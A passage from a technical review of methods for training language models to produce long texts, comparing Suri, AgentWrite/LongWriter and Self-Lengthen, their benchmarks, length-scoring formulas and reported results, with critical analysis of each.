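| Suri-I-ORPO | 56.6 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.3 | 50.0 | 70.6 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.3 | 47.9 | 86.6 | 69.4 |

The overall score is somewhat unfair to Suri because half of the requests are in Chinese, and the model's public description on Hugging Face, *Suri-I-ORPO*, lists English as its only language. On the English requests alone, it tied with a Llama model of similar size. It also had a higher length score than GPT-4 Turbo, a far more capable model. But it trailed both models on quality, even in English.

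The model's length gains also carried over only in part. When asked for texts averaging 8,000 words, it wrote 2,668 on average, compared with roughly 4,000 on Suri's own test. It had learned to write longer texts but not to match a requested length, and it overshot the shortest requests, writing 539 words on average when they averaged 294.

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reported an even weaker result on WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing requests in English and Chinese. Suri-I-ORPO scored 4.97 out of 10, against 6.35 for the same Llama model. The Chinese requests again lowered the average, but Suri-I-ORPO scored only 5.5 in English, compared with Llama's 6.9.

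It is unclear how much of this the Suri training caused. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned only one base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and neither later comparison includes that model without the Suri training. Mistral was older than the Llama model and may already have written worse. The researchers found little change after Suri training on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests need only short answers. Running the original Mistral model on the same writing requests would show whether the training made its writing worse.

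## August 2024: AgentWrite splits the task, and LongWriter learns from the result

Suri's long answers came from human authors. Two months after its release, Bai and colleagues published a way to have a model write them instead. Every model they tested stopped at around 2,000 words, and a model trained on such answers would stop there too. Their program, AgentWrite, therefore has a model write a long text in many short pieces and then joins them. They used the joined texts to train smaller models, named LongWriter, to write equally long texts in a single call.

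LongWriter also tests forcing GLM-4-9B-chat to continue by blocking its end token until the answer reaches the requested length. The model either kept repeating its answer or filled the space with repeated words and even emojis.

### A plan with word counts, then one section at a time

AgentWrite has two steps. In the first, the model turns the user's request into a plan with one line per paragraph, each giving a main point and a word count. The prompt requires every paragraph to have between 200 and 1,000 words. Bai and colleagues found that shorter paragraphs made the text fragmented and that GPT-4o often fell short of the target on longer ones. These "paragraphs" are really short sections, and the model may give each one a subtitle.

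In the second step, the model writes the sections in order, one per call. Each call contains the original request, the whole plan, all the text written so far, the plan's line for the next section, and an instruction to output only that section.

Re3 and DOC had written stories from outlines two years before AgentWrite, though Bai and colleagues describe their work as the first to use planning for complex long-form writing. AgentWrite is simpler than either system. It doesn't summarise earlier passages, because a context window of 128,000 tokens can hold all of them, and it doesn't choose between drafts or look for contradictions. Its main addition is a word count for each section, which splits a request too long for the model into several it can meet.

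AgentWrite makes the model re-read a lot of its own text. Suppose a user wants 10,000 words and the plan has 20 sections of 500 words. The first call has no earlier text to read, the second has 500 words, the third has 1,000, and the last has 9,500. To write 10,000 words, the model re-reads 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 95,000 words of its own text, plus 20 copies of the request and the plan. In general, n sections of w words require w × n(n − 1)/2 words of re-reading, so the re-reading grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For a text of 20,000 words in 40 sections, the model would re-read 390,000 words.

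Each call starts with the same request, plan and earlier text as the previous one, so software could in principle avoid much of this work by storing its computation for that shared beginning and processing only the newest section. Bai and colleagues assume no such reuse and say the repeated processing adds significant computation.

AgentWrite also doesn't check that the section lengths add up to the requested total. In the paper's illustration, a request for 30,000 words leads to a plan with 15 sections, and the three targets shown are 700, 800 and 500 words. Even if every section had the maximum of 1,000 words, the text would be half the requested length. This may be one reason GPT-4o with AgentWrite reached only about 20,000 words on LongWrite-Ruler, where requests go up to 30,000.

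### How LongBench-Write scores length

LongWrite-Ruler has only eight instructions and measures only length, so Bai and colleagues built a second test, LongBench-Write, to measure quality too. They took its 120 requests from user logs and rewrote them to remove personal details. Every request states a word count, and the requested texts include fiction, academic papers, news reports and forum posts.

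The length score compares the requested length l with the actual length l′:

length score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if l′ is greater than l

length score = 100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) otherwise

For a request for 10,000 words, the score works out as follows:

| Words written | Calculation | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 − (5 − 1)/2 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1 − (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | 50 |
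| 15,000 | 1 − (1.5 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.83 | 83 |

The formula penalizes short answers more than long ones because Bai and colleagues consider falling short the bigger problem. If the request is for 10,000 words, an answer of 20,000 words scores 67, the same as one of 6,000. This weighting would not suit people who have to fit a journal's word limit.

Scoring each answer separately is still much better than comparing average lengths. GPT-4o mini's length score was only 61.7 because some of its answers were far too long and many were far too short. The answers averaged 2,218 words, close to the requested average of 2,477, but their median was 1,455.

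GPT-4o grades the quality of each answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. The overall score, which averages length and quality, can be high even when a model fails completely on long texts, because 62 of the 120 requests are for fewer than 2,000 words and only 27 are for 4,000 or more. GPT-4o itself scored 78.6 overall, but its length score on those 27 requests was 5.6. The scores for the longest requests are therefore more informative here, but with so few requests, a single answer can move the average by almost four points.

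*LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, still evaluates its models on LongBench-Write, with a length score that likewise penalises overly short answers more heavily than overly long ones.

### GPT-4o with and without AgentWrite

Bai and colleagues applied AgentWrite only to the 58 requests for 2,000 words or more, since GPT-4o could already handle the others. They also tested a faster version that writes all the sections in parallel, so no call includes the text of earlier sections.

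| | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, 4,000 words or more | Quality, 4,000 words or more | Coherence, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 5.6 | 85.3 | 95.2 |
| With AgentWrite | 77.3 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 93.3 |
| With AgentWrite in parallel | 79.2 | 87.3 | 80.9 | 88.5 |

On requests for 4,000 words or more, the length score rose from 5.6 to 86.8, and quality improved slightly.

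Writing in parallel kept the length gains but lowered coherence by 4.8 points across all 120 requests. The answers to the 62 shorter requests were the same in every row of the table, so the whole drop comes from the 58 long ones, where it is roughly 10 points. A shared plan is evidently not enough to make sections fit together, and the re-reading is worthwhile.

By the same calculation, ordinary AgentWrite lowered coherence on the long requests by about 4 points and clarity by about 9, and raised breadth and depth by about 10. Bai and colleagues call the losses slight, which is fair for the averages they report but less fair for the texts AgentWrite actually wrote.

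They also sorted the answers to the 58 long requests by hand. Without AgentWrite, 20 of GPT-4o's answers were poor, often because it had written only an outline. With AgentWrite, only 5 were poor, but the texts felt somewhat mechanical. Some sections repeated earlier points, and almost every paragraph ended with a summary or a look ahead. This happens because the model writes each section as a separate task and has learned to finish short answers with a conclusion.

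AgentWrite helped weaker models less. On the longest requests, GLM-4-9B-chat's length score rose from 0.2 to 55.8 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 3.8 to 63.6, both below GPT-4o's 86.8. Splitting the task makes each piece easier, but the model still has to plan sensibly and keep each section to its word count.

### Training on the joined texts

To make training data, Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o to select 6,000 requests that needed answers of more than 2,000 words, half from the GLM-4 chat model's fine-tuning data and half from WildChat. A manual check confirmed that over 95% of them called for several thousand words. GPT-4o then answered the requests through AgentWrite. The researchers discarded the failures, about 0.2%, and removed leftover labels such as "paragraph 1" from the text.

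The resulting dataset, LongWriter-6k, pairs each original request with the finished text and leaves out the plan and the separate calls. The answers range from 2,000 to 32,000 words, but most are under 10,000 and fewer than 100 reach 20,000. Besides the missing and mismatched word counts described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that some of the answers were refusals.

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on these examples, mixed with 180,000 general ones so that the models would keep their other abilities. Four passes through the data turned GLM-4-9B into LongWriter-9B and Llama-3.1-8B into LongWriter-8B.

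Because only about 3% of the examples were long, it mattered how the training program weighted them. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the program has to combine the losses from a batch of answers into one number. Let Lᵢ be the total loss of answer i, Nᵢ its number of tokens and M the number of answers in the batch. Two ways to average are:

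by sequence: (1/M) × Σ (Lᵢ / Nᵢ)

by token: Σ Lᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

In a batch with one answer of 200 tokens and one of 10,000, averaging by sequence gives each answer half of the total weight, so a token in the short answer counts 50 times as much as a token in the long one. Averaging by token gives every token the same weight, so the long answer makes up 98% of the total. Bai and colleagues averaged by token because they found that averaging by sequence led to worse results on long outputs, but they published no scores for the comparison.

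The choice probably also affects where the model learns to stop. Every answer has one end token. Averaging by sequence would give the short answer's end token 50 times the weight of the long answer's, in a dataset where short answers already outnumber long ones by about 30 to 1.

*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024), published a few months earlier by some of the same researchers, had recommended the opposite. It trained models to handle long documents, and giving each example equal weight improved results on long tasks by about 10%. But the long part of those examples was mostly the input, which doesn't count toward the loss. In LongWriter the long part is the answer, so weighting examples equally reduces the weight of each token in the long answers the model is supposed to learn to write.

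The last stage was DPO, applied only to LongWriter-9B. It used about 50,000 general preference pairs and 4,000 long-writing pairs. For each long-writing pair, LongWriter-9B answered a request four times, and each answer was scored for quality and length. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random one of the other three became the rejected one. Unlike Suri's training, this uses the model's own weaker long texts as rejected examples, and it needs no new human comparisons.

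### LongWriter's scores and reach

| Model | Overall | Length score, 4,000 words or more | Quality, 4,000 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o with AgentWrite | 89.1 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 68.3 | 0.2 | 78.7 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat with AgentWrite | 80.8 | 55.8 | 78.6 |
| LongWriter-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| LongWriter-9B | 80.5 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
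| LongWriter-9B after DPO | 84.0 | 90.3 | 81.6 |

As Bai and colleagues point out, the fairest comparison is between GLM-4-9B-chat and LongWriter-9B after DPO, because both started from the same base model and used the same general training data. On the longest requests, which averaged 8,000 words, the length score rose from almost nothing to 90.3, and the average answer grew from 1,156 words to 8,598. Training also worked better than running AgentWrite on GLM-4-9B-chat. It avoids re-reading the earlier text, because the software keeps its computation for that text within a single call.

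LongWriter-9B takes about 55 seconds to write 10,000 tokens on one H800 processor. THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that released it, advertises more than 10,000 words within a minute. That seems optimistic for English, where 10,000 words take up at least 12,500 tokens by Google's ratio.

DPO raised LongWriter-9B's length score on the longest requests by 10 points and its quality score by about 4. Part of the length gain is unsurprising, since the test uses the same length formula that helped to pick the preferred answers. But human annotators also preferred the DPO version to the original LongWriter-9B in 58% of cases, and they rated it level with GPT-4o. That tie is less impressive for long texts, because GPT-4o without AgentWrite averaged only 1,549 words on the longest requests, so the annotators were often comparing a long text with a short one.

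On LongWrite-Ruler, the LongWriter models reached between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues attribute this limit to a shortage of longer training examples, which fits their earlier experiment on fine-tuning data. They suggest that training on longer examples could raise it to 100,000 words or more, but they didn't test this.

The LongWriter paper checked that the long outputs weren't just unrelated sections by having two other models predict about 100 of the texts token by token. Predictions improved toward the end of the texts, which suggests that the later parts depend on the earlier ones. But repetition, a known weakness of these texts, also improves predictions, because a sentence is much easier to predict the second time. The test therefore can't establish that a text is coherent, although it can rule out a random collection of sections.

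Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) independently tested LongWriter-9B in *HelloBench*, a collection of 647 writing tasks, and found that it wrote far more than other models. Its answers averaged 8,037 words when they asked for at least 8,000, and 10,010 when they asked for at least 16,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the next longest answers, averaged 5,549 words on the 16,000-word requests. But on a quality scale where any score above 0 is acceptable, LongWriter-9B scored −3.1 on the 8,000-word requests, while Claude scored 18.7 with shorter texts.

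Bai and colleagues reported that the long training data didn't make the model write too much, but every request in their test states a length. When Que and colleagues gave no word count, LongWriter-9B averaged 3,158 words, compared with 1,212 for GLM-4-9B. This is probably because many instructions in LongWriter-6k don't mention a length, which can train the model to write at length by default. The extra length was an advantage in writing stories and articles from a prompt, where LongWriter-9B scored higher than GLM-4-9B (34.5 against 21.2). But LongWriter-9B scored lower on answering questions (30.0 against 40.7) and much lower on summaries (−35.0 against −5.4).

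Control over exact length didn't improve much either. *LIFEBench* asked models for exact lengths between 16 and 8,192 words. LongWriter-9B missed the target by 52% on average, compared with 40% for GLM-4-9B-chat. LongWriter-8B missed by 102%, compared with 70% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Seven of the ten lengths are 1,024 words or fewer, so the averages are weak evidence about long texts, but they do suggest that LongWriter learned to write more without learning to match a requested length. When the request only set a minimum, LongWriter-9B did much better than GLM-4-9B-chat, scoring 86.8 against 68.3. In 2026 tests, LongWriter's output length also varied widely when the same request was repeated.

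### Removing the long data and adding the plan

Bai and colleagues also trained versions of LongWriter-9B on different data, all without DPO.

| Training data | Length score, all requests | Length score, 4,000 words or more | Quality, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 48.1 | 0 | 77.1 |
| General examples and LongWriter-6k | 78.6 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
| The same, with the plan at the start of each long answer | 80.9 | 81.4 | 81.8 |

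Training on LongWriter-6k raised the length score on the longest requests from complete failure to 80.3. It also raised quality by about 5 points, mostly through breadth and depth, which rose by 18 points. The judge had instructions to ignore length, but a longer text has room for more material, so the length and quality scores aren't really independent.

The last row shows whether a model writes better when it starts with a plan. Bai and colleagues put AgentWrite's plan at the start of each long training answer, and removed the plan from the model's output before grading. The length score rose by about 2 points and the quality score fell by half a point, both too small a change to matter. They suggest that the model had already learned to plan internally from the finished texts. That is possible, but the experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the model learned to imitate the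 form of a plan but not to make a useful one.

Later work on reinforcement learning favours the simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues trained a model with rewards for its finished text, and the version that planned before writing reached a rating of about 1,200 in their comparisons, against 700 for the version that didn't. Rewards make plans that lead to better texts more probable, whereas in SFT the model only has to reproduce the plan it is shown, whether or not it helps. The two studies used different models and tests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

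Most of the examples in LongWriter-6k probably added little. Chen and colleagues trained GLM-4-9B-chat on their 666 filtered examples and about 13,000 general ones. Their model scored 79.9 overall, compared with 80.5 for LongWriter-9B, after processing only 3.7% as many examples, counting repeats. The real reduction in training is smaller than that figure suggests, because GLM-4-9B-chat had already gone through general fine-tuning, which LongWriter-9B's training had to include.

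### What a student model inherits

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. LongWriter can write past the usual length limit of its teacher, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o produced the training answers using AgentWrite. Other traits of GPT-4o's writing still carried over.

AgentWrite had made GPT-4o's texts broader but less coherent and less clear. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in LongWriter-9B after DPO. It scored higher than GLM-4-9B-chat on breadth and depth (72.7 against 65.4), but lower on coherence (87.5 against 90.6) and clarity (83.1 against 86.3). They noticed awkward transitions and repeated patterns in the longer texts. Overall quality was almost the same, at 85.4 against 85.5, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

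The effect on quality varied with the kind of writing. Scores rose from 83.0 to 88.1 for academic texts, but fell from 82.6 to 76.1 for fiction and other creative writing and from 91.3 to 86.9 for news reports. Bai and colleagues suspect that writing in separate sections suits technical texts and disrupts stories. A report can treat each topic in turn and summarise as it goes, but a summary at the end of every scene would interrupt a story. The unchanged average therefore understates the problem for anyone who wants to generate novels.

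Such habits may be hard to remove with later training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, looked for traces of a teacher in its students' sentence structure. They replaced each word with its part of speech, counted sequences of three to five parts of speech, and compared the counts with those of several possible teachers. They studied twelve public models descended from students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Ten of these had since gone through reward-based or similar training without any new R1 answers. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, and correctly found no trace of it in the two base models that predated the distillation. The study didn't test LongWriter, and it examined sentence patterns rather than the structure of long texts. Still, 250 steps of DPO probably didn't remove GPT-4o's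 habits from LongWriter.

The quality scores are also harder to interpret because GPT-4o wrote LongWriter's long training texts and then graded its answers, so it may have favoured a style close to its own. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for GPT-4o's grades of its own texts, but it could also affect the grades it gave LongWriter. The human comparisons are some reassurance, though they don't separate long texts from short ones.

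Wu and colleagues, who include one of LongWriter's lead authors, later argued that training on text written by existing models limits a new model to roughly their quality, and that such text tends to be artificial and monotonous in structure. LongWriter's results are consistent with this. On the longest requests, it scored 77.3 for quality after SFT, about 10 points below GPT-4o with AgentWrite. DPO recovered about 4 of those points by having the model learn from the best of its own drafts instead of the teacher's.

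## October 2024: Self-Lengthen trains a model on its own extended drafts

LongWriter's long training texts came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones being trained. OpenAI's terms of use restrict training other models on its models' output, and the approach only works for developers who have access to a stronger model. In October 2024, Quan and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, published Self-Lengthen, which needs neither a stronger model nor human-written texts. A chat model drafts an answer, expands it piece by piece, and is then trained on the expanded version so that it can write at that length directly.

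### Expanding a draft past the model's limit

Self-Lengthen uses two copies of the same model. The Generator writes a draft from an instruction, and the Extender rewrites it as a longer version. In the first round, only their prompts differ. The Extender's prompt labels the draft an "original outline" and includes instructions to add more detail, description and subheadings, but none to continue past the draft's ending.

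Asking for the whole expansion in one call doesn't get far. The expanded version is itself an answer, so a model that usually stops at around 1,200 words will struggle to turn a 1,200-word draft into 2,400 words. Quan and colleagues therefore use two calls. If the draft has 1,200 words and every part of it doubles in length, the steps are:

| Step | What happens | Words of expanded text |
|---|---|---|
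| First call | The Extender expands the first 600 words of the draft | 1,200 |
| Cut | The program drops the last third of that expansion | 800, covering roughly the first 400 words of the draft |
| Second call | The Extender gets the whole draft, with the 800 words as the start of its answer, and continues to the end | 2,400 |

The first call stays within the model's output limit because it expands only half the draft. That half can double in length and still be no longer than an answer the model already writes.

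In this example, the second call has to add 1,600 words, which is more than the model usually writes, so halving doesn't explain how it succeeds. That call also depends on the 800 words already written, which show the model how much detail each part of the draft should get. The model tends to continue at the same level of detail.

Quan and colleagues include a worked example that shows why they drop the last third of the Extender's first output. The draft is a 553-word story about a boy named Max who finds a magical book in his attic. The Extender turned the first half of the draft into a complete story, which ended with Max looking back on the day he found the book. Left in, that ending would have come in the middle of the final text. With the last third removed, the text broke off while Max was still reading, and the second call continued to the draft's real ending. The result had 1,071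 words, about half from each call.

Bai and colleagues had written two months earlier that neither model-written training data nor repeated rounds of SFT could overcome the length limit, since existing models can't write past it. They kept that statement when they published LongWriter at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Taken literally, it is wrong, because GPT-4o wrote all of the long texts produced by their own AgentWrite. The statement makes sense only for answers written in a single call. Both AgentWrite and Self-Lengthen get around the limit by joining text from several calls. Self-Lengthen then repeats the process, so a length that took several calls in one round can be reached in a single draft in the next.

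### One round of training

Each round begins with new instructions. The program picks two instructions at random from a pool and has the model write a similar third one. The model then rejects any new instructions that don't suit a long answer. The example run in the code that Quan and colleagues released uses 5,000 instructions and three rounds.

For each instruction, the Generator writes a draft and the Extender expands it three times, each time starting from the previous result, for a total of seven calls per text. The gains can shrink quickly. The first expansion took Max's story from 553 words to 1,071, but the second added only 24%, reaching 1,325 words, and the third 16%, reaching 1,538.

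Much of the added text in that story is description. Max finds the book after about 70 words in the draft and after more than 400 in the final version, which first describes his town, his house and his nickname. This is only one example, but it fits the Extender's instructions, which are to enrich existing content instead of adding to the plot. A story that reaches 8,000 words this way may still have the plot of a much shorter one.

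Quan and colleagues then use simple rules to remove failed expansions. They discard a text if it isn't at least 20% longer than the draft, keeps repeating the same phrases or sentences, doesn't end with normal punctuation, or switches into another language. These rules catch broken texts, but not contradictions or padding. The final version of Max's story says at least four times, in different words, that the magic lies within him, which a search for repeated phrases would miss.

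The next step, length-biased sampling, drops some of the shorter texts so that the average grows faster. Let r be a text's length percentile, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest, and let U be a random number between 0 and 1. The program keeps the text if

U > 2 × (1 − r)³

| Length percentile r | Chance of being dropped |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 100% |
| 0.3 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 5% |
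| 0.9 | 0.2% |

Quan and colleagues write that this drops about half of the texts. If the percentiles are spread evenly, the true share is about 40%. Their figure probably comes from averaging the formula without capping it at 1, which gives exactly one half, although the right-hand side is greater than 1 for the shortest fifth of texts. In their comparison, lengths grew much faster with this sampling than without it, and quality scores were no worse.

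The remaining texts train both copies. The Generator learns to write the expanded text from the instruction alone, and the Extender learns to produce it from the instruction and the draft. Before training the Extender, the program removes a random 15% of the draft's lines. The Extender then has to supply missing content as well as lengthen what remains, which Quan and colleagues expect will make it better at expanding text.

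After the last round, the researchers collect the drafts and expansions from every round, count their words, and have the original model rewrite each instruction to include a matching length requirement. They then fine-tune the original model on the rewritten instructions and their answers, and this becomes the final model rather than either copy. Without the rewriting, the training data would pair the same instruction with answers of very different lengths, and nothing in the instruction would explain the difference.

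### Three rounds, and the link to Qwen2.5

Average length roughly doubled in each round, from about 1,000 words at the start to about 8,000 after three rounds. The quality scores GPT-4o gave the texts dropped slightly as they got longer, a drop Quan and colleagues call negligible. They report no results beyond 8,000 words. The code allows more rounds, but it is unclear whether the doubling would continue or small losses in quality would add up.

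The wording of the Extender's prompt also affects style. The researchers ran the three rounds once asking for richer paragraphs and once asking for more examples and subparagraphs. Among texts of 4,000 to 6,000 words, the second prompt led to 10% more paragraphs on average. This makes the training set easy to customise, but a poorly chosen sentence in the prompt would affect every text.

Quan and colleagues say their method was used in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's 2024 model family, and raised its output length from 1,000 words to 8,000. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) only partly supports this. It cites the Self-Lengthen paper for its long training answers but describes backtranslation, which means writing instructions for existing long texts. The team also added length constraints and used an older Qwen model to filter out poor pairs. Both accounts can be true if the team used both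 kinds of data, but Qwen2.5's longer answers don't clearly show that Self-Lengthen works.

They also use different units. The technical report gives an increase from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. By Google's ratio, 8,000 English words would be at least 10,000 tokens.

Qwen2.5 still did poorly at matching long target lengths in independent tests. *LIFEBench* tested the versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters on texts of exactly 4,096 and 8,192 words, and they missed the target length by 51% to 75% on average. The 8,000-token cap can't explain all of the misses, because an English text of 4,096 words would fit within it, though one of 8,192 words wouldn't.

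### Comparing three sources of training data

Older methods get long training answers by backtranslation from human texts, as in Suri, or from a plan-and-write pipeline like AgentWrite. To compare Self-Lengthen with them, Quan and colleagues built a benchmark called LonGen. Its 240 requests come from the logs of Alibaba's own service, and GPT-4o reworded them for privacy. Half are in English and half in Chinese, and all ask for between 2,000 and 8,000 words. More than half are for creative or academic writing, and the rest include requests for business documents, journalism and technical documentation.

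The requests state their lengths in four ways, each with its own target range:

| Request | Range that gets full marks |
|---|---|
| About x words | 0.8x to 1.2x |
| Between a and b words | a to b |
| More than x words | x to 1.5x |
| Fewer than x words | 0.5x to x |

Outside the range, the score for an answer of y words falls in a straight line:

length score = 100 × max(0, 2y/minimum − 1) if the answer is too short

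length score = 100 × max(0, 3 − 2y/maximum) if the answer is too long

When a prompt asks for "about 6,000 words", an answer of 4,800 to 7,200 words scores 100 for length, one of 3,600 words scores 50, and one of 2,400 words scores 0. GPT-4o grades quality separately on seven aspects, including coherence, consistency and creativity.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each kind of data. The backtranslation set combined 3,000 texts from Suri with 3,000 Chinese texts from the web, and GPT-4o wrote the plan-and-write set.

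| Training data | Qwen: length | Qwen: quality | Llama: length | Llama: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.4 | 81.7 | 2.4 | 79.4 |
| Backtranslation | 58.3 | 85.7 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
| Plan-and-write | 58.5 | 85.5 | 49.4 | 82.9 |
| Self-Lengthen | 60.5 | 85.8 | 51.6 | 83.4 |

All three kinds of data greatly improved Qwen's length following. Even the weakest of the three Qwen models scored above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.0) and far above GPT-4o (15.0). The differences among the three kinds of data were small by comparison. Self-Lengthen beat plan-and-write by about 2 points on length with both models. On quality with Qwen, it beat backtranslation by 0.1 points and plan-and-write by 0.3.

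A 2-point lead on 240 requests could easily be chance. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible when many answers get 0 or 100, each average has a standard error of more than 2 points. Quan and colleagues report only one training run for each combination. LonGen may also favour Self-Lengthen slightly, because LonGen's requests and Self-Lengthen's seed instructions both came from user logs. The researchers checked that no test request appeared in the training data, but Self-Lengthen's training instructions may still resemble the test requests more closely than Suri's do.

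Self-Lengthen matched the other methods with fewer resources. Its training texts came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they worked at least as well as texts from GPT-4o.

The Llama quality scores are less trustworthy. GPT-4o gives whole-number grades, so an average over 240 answers can take only certain values. The published scores for the three fine-tuned Llama models aren't among those values, but they exactly match averages over 17 answers for backtranslation, 17 for plan-and-write and 15 for Self-Lengthen. GPT-4o therefore seems to have graded only a small sample of the answers. Backtranslation's drop to 43.0 is too large to be due to chance in sampling, but Self-Lengthen's half-point lead over plan-and-write is too small to show a real difference.

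Length following also remained weak for the longest texts. When requests named 6,000 to 8,000 words, the Self-Lengthen version of Qwen scored 47.1, and the other two versions did no better. In that range, it scored 30.8 on requests that set a minimum and 77.5 on those that set a maximum. At 2,000 to 4,000 words, it scored higher on minimums (69.1) than on maximums (57.7). This pattern suggests that the model adjusts its length too little, writing too much when the target is low and too little when the target is high.

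### Why backtranslation worked for one model and not others

Backtranslation gave good results with Qwen, but it had failed for Bai and colleagues when they added backtranslated examples to their general training data. The table compares the resulting model on LongBench-Write with two others they trained from the same base.

| Training data | Length score, 2,000–4,000 words | Length score, 4,000 words or more |
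|---|---|---|
| General examples only | 25.7 | 0 |
| General examples and 6,000 backtranslated ones | 18.1 | 0 |
| General examples and LongWriter-6k | 76.0 | 80.3 |

Bai and colleagues also concluded that backtranslation significantly harms quality, but that claim seems to rest partly on a misprint. They give the backtranslation model an overall quality score of 70.0, compared with 77.1 for the model trained on general examples only. But the backtranslation model's quality scores in the four length ranges average about 76, and its combined score for length and quality is also consistent only with a quality score of about 76. The real loss is therefore closer to 1 point than to 7. This correction doesn't change the finding that the backtranslation model failed on length.

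Missing length requirements are a likely cause. Quan and colleagues added them to all the instructions in their comparison, using the same prompts as for their own data. This makes the comparison fairer, but their 58.3 for backtranslation is therefore not a score for Suri's data as published.

Missing lengths can't be the only cause, because most instructions in LongWriter-6k didn't mention a length either, and that dataset worked well in the same mixture. GPT-4o wrote the texts in LongWriter-6k, while those in the other dataset were messy web pages. The datasets also differ in whether real users wrote the instructions.

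The instructions may matter more. Backtranslated instructions can be much more detailed than real requests, so a model trained on both could learn to write at length only when an instruction looks backtranslated, and keep giving short answers to ordinary requests. The risk is greatest when most of the examples are ordinary, as 97% were for Bai and colleagues. Quan and colleagues mention only long examples in their fine-tuning data, in which case their model would have had no short answers to learn from during fine-tuning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Adding length requirements to Bai and colleagues' backtranslated examples, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the failure comes from leaving those requirements out.

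Neither account explains why the same backtranslated data failed with Llama. Llama's length score was 9.6 for requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words and 35.6 for requests of 6,000 to 8,000, the opposite of the usual trend. It also repeated itself often, so it was probably writing far too much. Quan and colleagues suggest that the two models saw different amounts of human-written text in pretraining, or that the training software was responsible, because they trained Qwen on an internal system and Llama on a public one. With only one run on each model, a bad training setting is as plausible as a real difference between them.

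### Human ratings and side effects

Quan and colleagues also had people rate the training data. For each method, raters scored 15 instructions and their answers from 1 to 10, with answers spread between 2,000 and 8,000 words. Self-Lengthen's answers scored higher than both GPT-4o's plan-and-write texts and the human-written texts used for backtranslation.

It would be surprising if a model with 7 billion parameters really wrote better than people who write books and fan fiction. Some of the Suri texts stop before their ending, and raters would reasonably mark them down for that. For each answer, the raters also received a summary of about 400 words and GPT-4o's list of the answer's strengths and weaknesses. They were told to form their own judgement, but someone facing 8,000 words may rely heavily on the summary, which can't convey the quality of the prose.

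The most useful comparison in this test is with the plan-and-write texts by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, because the same model wrote Self-Lengthen's answers. Self-Lengthen's answers scored substantially higher, and the difference must come from the method or the instructions. They also had a larger share of distinct word sequences, which indicates more varied wording. Expanding a whole draft may avoid some of the mechanical structure that comes from writing each section as a separate task. However, the sample was very small, with 15 texts per method.

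GPT-4o also compared answers from the fine-tuned Qwen models in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first answer. It favoured Self-Lengthen over both alternatives. In its detailed grades, Self-Lengthen raised Qwen's creativity score by 9.0 points and engagement by 6.8, but lowered clarity by 2.3. Backtranslation and plan-and-write changed the scores in much the same way, so the loss of clarity probably comes with longer texts in general.

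The researchers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and AlignBench, which grades answers to Chinese requests out of 10.

| Training data | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: AlignBench | Llama: MMLU | Llama: AlignBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.9 | 7.06 | 69.7 | 4.61 |
| Backtranslation | 72.6 | 7.04 | 64.7 | 3.42 |
| Plan-and-write | 72.3 | 7.05 | 66.5 | 5.15 |
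| Self-Lengthen | 72.5 | 6.99 | 67.0 | 5.04 |

They call the losses negligible, which is true for Qwen, but Llama lost 2.7 points on MMLU, a noticeable drop for a model that was only supposed to learn to write longer answers. Llama's gain on AlignBench may simply reflect the Chinese text in the new training data.

### Later work on self-extension

Que and Rong (2025) try to get longer answers by changing the numbers that tell a model where each token sits in the text. Their method, Position ID Compression, shrinks these numbers for the text so far, which leads the model to write more, plausibly because a late point in the answer then looks like an early one, where texts seldom end. Like Self-Lengthen, the method relies on abilities the model already has.

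*Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) applies a similar idea to reading, using models that handle short texts to build training data for handling long ones. Training on short examples alone was not enough, as a model fine-tuned only on instructions of up to 4,000 tokens scored 83.0 on the shortest inputs tested but 46.6 on the longest. However, GPT-4o produced the training data in the main experiments, so the models learned from a stronger teacher rather than improving on their own.

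*Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (2025), a position paper, criticises Suri and LongWriter-6k for matching real demand poorly and relying on synthetic data. It argues that synthetic text often lacks the subtle connections between distant parts of a real text, and recommends collecting long documents from experts and industry and mixing them with synthetic ones. The criticism of synthetic text applies even more strongly to Self-Lengthen, because all its long answers come from the model being trained.

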